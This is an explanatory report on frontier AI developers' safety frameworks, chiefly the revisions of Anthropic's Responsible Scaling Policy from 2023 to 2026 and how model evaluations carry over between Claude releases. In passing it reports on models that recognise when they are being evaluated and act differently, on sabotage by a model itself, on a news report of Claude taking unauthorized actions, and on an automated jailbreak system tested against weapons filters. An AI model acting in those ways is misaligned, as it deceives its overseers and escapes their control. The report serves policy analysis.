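# Keeping safety evaluations and commitments consistent across frontier AI model releases

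## What developers promise and publish when they release a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Only a few companies build them, and most of these companies publish a safety framework, a set of rules for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks address catastrophic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and highly autonomous models. Few deal with harms such as large-scale discrimination.

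The companies write these rules themselves and revise them often. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, 43 in total. The models change even faster. To find out whether the newest model was checked as strictly as its predecessor, a reader may have to compare two versions of the rules, two sets of tests and two reports, and then work out which differences matter.

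### From test result to release

Most frameworks follow roughly the same sequence. The developer describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Before release, and often during training, staff run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can enable severe harm. They compare the results with the threshold. If the model has reached it, the developer has to add safeguards, such as misuse filters, monitoring, access limits, or better protection against model theft. Someone then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

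That last judgement normally rests with the company. Nvidia's framework, for instance, has five risk levels. A business-unit leader must approve a model at the fourth level, and an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee, must approve one at the fifth. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to validate such a decision before release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes did not make clear who had the authority to decide.

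Developers publish a system card, which some companies call a model card, when they release a model. It reports the test results, basic facts about how the model was trained, and the model's limits. The card gives evidence about one model covered by the developer's framework, whose promises apply to all future models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is typical in its coverage of severe risks. Anthropic tested whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons or automate AI research, and also tested for high-stakes misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend). The company concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model.

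### One commitment from start to finish

A framework is made up of if-then commitments. In each one, a developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), based on the worry that a model could serve as an expert adviser on weapons of mass destruction.

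For the "if" half, Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A model meets the threshold if it can coach this attacker to a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help a novice build a weapon. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. A laboratory study in which novices attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute is a tolerable approximation, but it is expensive and takes months that developers may not have. When Karnofsky wrote, most developers relied on far cheaper tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. These tests are deliberately easier than the real task,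 so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be much use as a weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that it would be.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, because a better prompt, further training or extra tools might bring out abilities that a casual test misses. A high score can also mislead if the model has memorised similar problems. For these reasons, a developer can leave a buffer and act when the model appears to be near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

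If the model comes too close, the developer may release it only in a form that would reliably keep a determined attacker from getting the advice. The developer can train the model to refuse, use another AI system to watch for harmful requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. A red team, a group whose job is to break the protections, then tries to extract the advice, and the safeguards count as sufficient only if the team fails. The developer also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training. If the developer cannot meet both requirements, it should not deploy the model or even store it, and it probably has to pause work on stronger ones. If it can, the people in charge approve the release and the findings go into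 the system card.

Bengio and colleagues report that several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution in 2025. Their models had set off early warnings, or staff could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and then went by the name ARC Evals, introduced the concept in 2023 while consulting with several parties. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September of that year. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company picked out as perhaps its most notable feature a commitment to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures. (The policy has since gone through a long series of revisions; the index in METR's *Published company policies* runs to version 3.4.)

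METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, describes what a good policy should contain. A developer should state which observations would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it needs, how it will catch early warning signs, and whether it is prepared to pause. It should also let others verify that it follows the policy, and it should not change the policy in a rushed or opaque way. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

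Governments took up the idea on 21 May 2024, when Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the signatories, which include Chinese and Emirati firms as well as the large American ones. They agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows the companies to change their approaches, but requires them to "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates".

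Four more companies joined later. Of the twenty, twelve have published frameworks that METR counts: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices.

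METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) divides the twelve frameworks, as they stood in December 2025, into nine parts.

| Part of the framework | What the developer settles there | Frameworks that have it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which dangerous abilities call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | How to prevent theft of the model | 11 |
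| Deployment safeguards | How to keep users from exploiting dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When to hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When to stop building | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How to avoid underestimating the model in tests | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees compliance, inside and outside the company | 12 |
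| Updates | How the framework itself may change | 12 |

All twelve developers have provisions for changing their framework, but only eight set out conditions under which they would stop developing a model. The table records whether a framework includes each part, not how strict that part is, so two frameworks with the same entries can have very different requirements. California and the European Union, among others, now legally require large developers to maintain such documents.

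### Four things that can change

A developer can change the text of its commitments, its tests, its reporting or its safeguards between releases. Each can change without the others, so a reader who follows only one will miss changes to the rest.

Changes to the text are the easiest to see, at least for someone who has both versions. The edits that matter are material changes, which alter what a commitment requires and not only its wording. Totals can hide these changes. In the March 2025 edition of the same survey, METR counted nine frameworks that covered the timing of evaluations. It counted nine again in December, but Meta had joined the list and xAI had dropped off. Over the same months, by METR's count, xAI's framework gained accountability measures and conditions for halting deployment.

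A developer can change its tests without changing a word of its framework. Anthropic skipped much of the manual testing for Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning that it had already assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos. The review *Claude Opus 4.8* accepts this reasoning but criticizes the omission, because good testing habits need practice.

One word can change the scope of a commitment. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic restated a commitment from the previous model's card as applying to "all future models" above a certain capability. A few days later it corrected this to "all future frontier models". In the changelog of that model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic describes the edit as restoring the original language. The example also shows that some promises appear in system cards, where someone reading only the framework would miss them.

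Developers can release the same model with different safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. Readers can therefore learn little about the risk from a release from a capability score alone.

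### How the same rule can come to protect less

An unchanged framework is not necessarily safer than a rewritten one, because the baseline for a threshold can move while its wording stays the same. In its threshold for biological weapons at the High level, OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021, which is a fixed baseline. Amazon measures it against other publicly available research or tools, which change over time.

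Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice with the tools of 2021 has a 1 percent chance of success, and that three successive models raise this to 5, 9 and 13 percent. Suppose also that both rules require stronger safeguards once a model adds ten percentage points. The third model adds twelve points to the fixed baseline, so it crosses the threshold. But if the moving baseline counts earlier public models as available tools, each model adds only four points and none crosses the threshold, even though the novice's chance has grown thirteenfold and the rule's wording hasn't changed.

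There is a case for the moving baseline, because withholding a model that adds nothing to what anyone can already use disadvantages its users and may protect nobody. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. But if several developers all reason this way, they can raise the total risk in steps that are each too small to call for a response.

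Rewriting a framework can extend its protections. In March 2025, METR recorded four areas of risk in Google DeepMind's framework. By December, the company had added harmful manipulation, the systematic changing of people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The new threshold is exploratory, but the older framework had no threshold for this ability.

### Why consistency is hard

The inexpensive tests described above can rule out danger only while models do poorly on them. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them or rules out danger. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a review of Anthropic's July 2026 release, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that the company was "going on vibes". A developer can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but it must then run the new test on older models to compare them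 with the new one. Keeping the old test does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Bengio and colleagues point out that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and may behave differently than they would in use, so the same questions may not measure the same thing in a newer model.

Developers' policies may also not specify when the risks from a new capability require more safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation, but the company wrote that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Karnofsky concedes that today's commitments may look ill-conceived later. But developers can prepare for some risks without foreseeing all of them because, he adds, many different threats call for the same safeguards, such as strong security for model weights.

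Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 followed on 30 June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The gaps are 33, 24 and 39 days. A study that gave its novices the six months Karnofsky allows his attacker would take longer than the whole period from the first of these releases to the fourth. At this pace, a developer has good reason to reuse earlier findings and argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, which is reasonable if the earlier assessment was sound.

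Finally, a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a competitor that does not. METR recognized this problem in 2023 and suggested an exception that would let a developer continue scaling if other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. With such a clause, a framework's requirements depend partly on what rivals do, and a developer can relax its safeguards without breaking its own rules.

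The pressure appears to have weakened companies' promises to pause development. In July 2026, the news site Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute is a critic of the industry, and its chair, Max Tegmark, accused the companies of "sprinting toward a cliff", so the reviewers' judgment needs checking against the text of the commitments.

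## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

The charge that companies have weakened their promises to pause is easiest to check for Anthropic, which keeps old versions of its policy online. It published nine numbered versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first, Anthropic promised to stop if safeguards fell behind. The latest has narrower commitments, a list of public goals and regular reports on risk.

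### The first version and its AI Safety Levels

Version 1.0 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the set of protections for the models of that time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. The commitment to pause applied if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0 that safeguards had been difficult to specify for models still several generations away.

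Anthropic already suspected that a single company could not build some of the later safeguards, such as strong protection against misuse by states. It hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help. It also hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition for launching a model.

Version 1.0 required Anthropic to test its models every three months, to spend 1 percent of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities, and to leave a buffer, equal to a sixfold scale-up, between a model that passed its tests and one that would be dangerous. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Staff had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step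 by step, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

### Version 2 and the approach to the thresholds

Anthropic added the flexibility in version 2.0, released in October 2024, by extending the three-month interval to six months and dropping the sixfold buffer. The remedy in two of the four cases therefore included relaxing the rule. Anthropic made these changes because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests, and because nobody could yet reliably predict how large a buffer had to be.

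The company also stopped naming its tests in advance. Staff now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Such a case can include new evidence that a fixed test would miss, but it is harder for an outsider to judge than a test score that can be checked against a number. In the same revision, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help) into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation, and added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. According to Anthropic, the models it then kept under ASL-2 safeguards had not reached any threshold for potentially harmful capabilities.

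In version 2.1, released in March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold for AI research in two and added another for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It also withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. This meant Anthropic could begin using ASL-3 safeguards without first deciding how to recognise a model that needed ASL-4.

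Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. Its models had clearly approached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but the company could not establish whether they had crossed it. Shortly before the activation, on 14 May, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of the policy, which narrowed the range of attackers from whom the ASL-3 security standard requires it to protect its model weights. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence.

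This revision, which Anthropic called minor, is a material change in the sense used here because it shortens the list of attackers that the safeguards have to stop. The company argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's protections across many kinds of request, than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. For AI research, the main concern was sabotage by the model itself, which does not depend on theft. These arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic made the edit in the same month that the standard took effect, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company had reassessed the threat or its defences against insiders were not ready.

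The first AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, came next. A model would reach it if it could do all the work of a junior researcher employed by Anthropic remotely. The company would then have to write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risk from a model with harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic replaced the threshold two weeks later.

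### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The opening summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic removed this language, and with it the implied promise to pause, but did not lower any safeguard already in place.

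The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
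|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and share the most worrying threats with policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
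| Widely trusted AI systems that could plausibly carry out high-stakes sabotage | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research | Ambitious security research, close monitoring of internal development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and externally reviewed Risk Reports | Strong arguments that users with state backing, company insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

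For known weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendation but does not guarantee it. The difference between what it recommends and what it commits to is largest for automated research, where the company writes that it cannot guarantee any level of safety by itself. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic once committed to a particular security standard for more capable models, but now only recommends it. The standard is Level 4 of the five levels that RAND, an American research institute, uses to rank defences against the theft of model weights, and it would protect against state-level attackers.

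Some parts of the new text are firmer. In defining the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This is a fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons. On the other hand, the company removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories, along with references to cyber operations, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the policy. (Zhu's *Silent Revision* counts the changes that Anthropic did not announce.)

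### The new threshold for AI research

Version 3.0 replaced the two thresholds for AI research with one, which a model would cross if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This had been Anthropic's working definition of the higher of the two old thresholds, so the change removed the lower one, which Opus 4.6 had come close to reaching. Version 3.0 also dropped the commitment to write an affirmative case, although Anthropic now covers some of the same material in its Risk Reports.

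The new definition did not make clear whether Anthropic meant doubling the speed of AI progress or doubling the productivity of its researchers, which may have a much smaller effect. In April, version 3.1 clarified that it meant the speed of progress. As of version 3.4, Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly caused much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

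Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the speed of progress means. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these increase effective scale 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years increase it 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so progress has doubled in speed when effective scale grows 81-fold, rather than 18-fold, in a single year.

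In July Anthropic also settled how the threshold applies if AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose progress would have dropped from ninefold to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI kept it at ninefold. Two years of threefold progress equal one year of ninefold progress, so the models would have doubled the speed of progress. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace would not have risen. It wants the threshold to mark the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and steady progress might stay steady. The reasoning is sound for that purpose, but it means that models could be doing a large share of the company's research before Anthropic declares the threshold crossed. The old threshold, which was based on entry-level work, would have been more likely to be crossed by that stage.

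### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the new policy keeps some commitments to delay. They apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know which situation it is in.

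Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt. It does not promise to delay a model to do so.

The company introduced two kinds of public document alongside these narrower promises. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated safety goals. Every three to six months, a Risk Report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some board members, must also approve the report.

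### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the total risk depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the company with the weakest protections sets the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

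The company also doubts that it could have met the higher levels alone. It found ASL-3 feasible at reasonable cost, but RAND's Level 5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber powers. RAND judged that level "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had counted on governments to act when models crossed its thresholds. It thought that federal safety policy had made little progress and that its own ambiguous test results gave it a weak case for asking others to act. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

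Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold. Announcing that it had would have obliged the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause, so the public could have received a misleading picture of the danger. The new policy weakens this motive by attaching fewer obligations to the announcement. But those obligations would have provided protection, so greater candour helps only if someone acts on what Anthropic discloses.

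Much of the disagreement is about what a pause by one company would achieve. Anthropic expects that it would mostly hand the lead to less careful developers. Williams and Freund think a pause could also have credibly signaled that the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments and competitors to act. They argue that a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but releases the model anyway would not have the same effect.

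### How firm the promise had been

Anthropic had never promised to pause in all circumstances. In a footnote to version 1.0, it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case in which a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

Version 2.0 had a much broader exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. A competitor with weaker safeguards was enough to trigger the exception, without an emergency or a malicious actor, and such competitors are common in a competitive industry. Anthropic did not list the broader clause among the notable changes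 in its changelog, where it wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

A good part of the loosening therefore took place in October 2024, sixteen months before version 3.0. The 2026 version changed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began from a high level of protection and would have had to invoke an exception to go lower. Now it begins from a lower level and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Either policy could lead to the same safeguards on the same model, but a company that has to invoke an exception must explain why, which gives critics a stated reason to dispute.

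Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the many readers who believed the promise was binding. They also quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as saying that the biggest change in version 3.0 was the move away from implied commitments to pause.

### The criticism, and GovAI's verdict

Anthropic seems to have given up its promise to pause because it expected to be unable to keep it, not because a pause was already due. Crossing the AI research threshold would have required a written case about the risks, and Anthropic had just published something similar for Opus 4.6. The safeguards it considered unachievable belonged to higher levels, and it wrote openly that it was restructuring the policy before reaching them. The harshest reading, that Anthropic withdrew the promise just as it began to apply, has some support because the company removed the threshold only two weeks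 after admitting it could barely rule out having crossed it. Anthropic's apparent reason may also be little comfort to people who had relied on the promise, since a commitment to pause matters only when keeping it is difficult.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about model releases, even if it does everything it has promised. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but, in Mowshowitz's words, "They decide what is a good argument." This criticism is largely right about releases, except in the situations covered by the appendix. It is less fair to the policy as a whole, because Anthropic has unconditionally promised to keep its ASL-3 protections and publish Risk Reports, and outsiders can at least check whether a report has appeared.

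Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They think removing the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding any transparency. The removal troubles them less than it does others, partly because of the escape clause and partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

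Williams and Freund compare three courses that were open to the company. It could have kept the promise and paused, though it believed it would then lose its place in the field. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered something else in return. They prefer the third course because they would rather have honesty about constraints than commitments that a company will not follow.

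Their approval is conditional. They argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. It could also have made easy promises that depend on nobody else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. Under most of the new system, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports.

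### Tracking a goal that does not bind

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) includes a dated log of changes, which had twelve entries by 19 October. When the company finishes or substantially alters a goal, it moves the old wording to an archive, *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), so readers can compare the outcome with the original aim.

| Goal | Original target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
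| Choose and begin one to three unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Complete by 2 April; Anthropic then set goals for two projects |
| List the components and costs of a working environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, then reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Complete |
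| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Complete on 29 March; Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, with parts of it unfinished |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants in its bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October 2026 |

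Anthropic's goal on jailbreaks had a clear test. An internal method had to get past the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants combined in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic built an automated system and ran it on eight questions against each of three generations of the biological weapons filters. In the 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, but it had stated the standard eight months in advance.

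Anthropic retired its goal on Claude's constitution 18 days after the target date, while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. The constitution is a public document about the character and principles that Anthropic wants its models to have. The company had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against the constitution, and to test its methods thoroughly on models that it had deliberately given bad aims. It started checking the data but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It also tested its methods less extensively than it had planned.

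Anthropic's explanation for dropping the data checks is good if the checks were sensitive enough to find a problem. The shortfall in testing is harder to reconcile with its stated aim of not making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. But Anthropic discloses both in the log, next to the original wording, and few safety commitments in the industry come with that much detail about how they failed.

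The log also matters for interpreting the policy itself. Anthropic explains in a footnote to version 3.4 that its own plan for each threshold only summarises commitments from the Roadmap and other documents. The plan for automated AI research includes systematic alignment assessments, but Anthropic retired the goal behind that item in October. The company still carries out such assessments and reports them in its system cards. Even so, it can shrink its plan for the most serious threshold by editing a web page, without publishing a new version of the policy or a redline. That threshold may be near, since Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027.

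The smaller revisions of 2026 mostly concern oversight. In version 3.2 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for outside review of a Risk Report. In version 3.4 it narrowed the group of employees who must receive the complete reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, and committed to disclosing when it removes material from the public version. In version 3.1 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it, and it used that freedom within months.

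### The delays of 2026

On 1 September 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its usual work. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies across the industry had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

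On 30 November Amodei announced a further delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, and that it moved more than 100 technical staff to this work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse.

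The policy did not require any of this. The appendix's commitments to delay depend on a highly capable model and on what competitors are doing, and Amodei did not invoke them. The decision is evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would never slow down once it had dropped the promise. But it does not replace the promise, because the company chose the length of the delay and could start again in January with the work unfinished without breaking any commitment in the policy. Amodei has also not changed position on a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

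*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came while Anthropic faced mounting criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners, and that the company's shares rose on the news. The rise is weak evidence that a pause need not be ruinous, because investors were reacting to a short one.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage of the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Its median estimate, given in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), is only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.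 The two assessments are compatible. A company can lose much of its lead in a six-week delay that does little to slow AI progress, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Lifland expects more from another measure in the same essay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable, a rule the company calls an experiment. Keeping to the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, according to the group's model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland would also prefer a longer wait, but sees some value in practising a technique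 that companies may later need to use for months at a time.

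## How Anthropic assesses each new Claude model against the last

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Claude Mythos 5.1. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic mostly describes how the model differs from Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, and it takes its overall argument about misalignment from the Risk Report it published in August.

Anthropic explains in the Mythos 5.1 system card that each system card describes how a new model changes the assessment in the latest Risk Report. If a model does not advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip expensive work such as trials with human participants, because the results would probably not change the assessment. It may also spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. These shortcuts can carry an error in one model's assessment over to the next.

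The conclusions have barely changed since July. The table's last row comes from *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review that quotes from the November card.

| Model | Release (2026) | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Automated AI research | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Not crossed | Not crossed | Very low |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not crossed | Not crossed | Low |
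| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Not crossed | Not crossed | Low |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Not crossed | Not crossed | Low |

### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.

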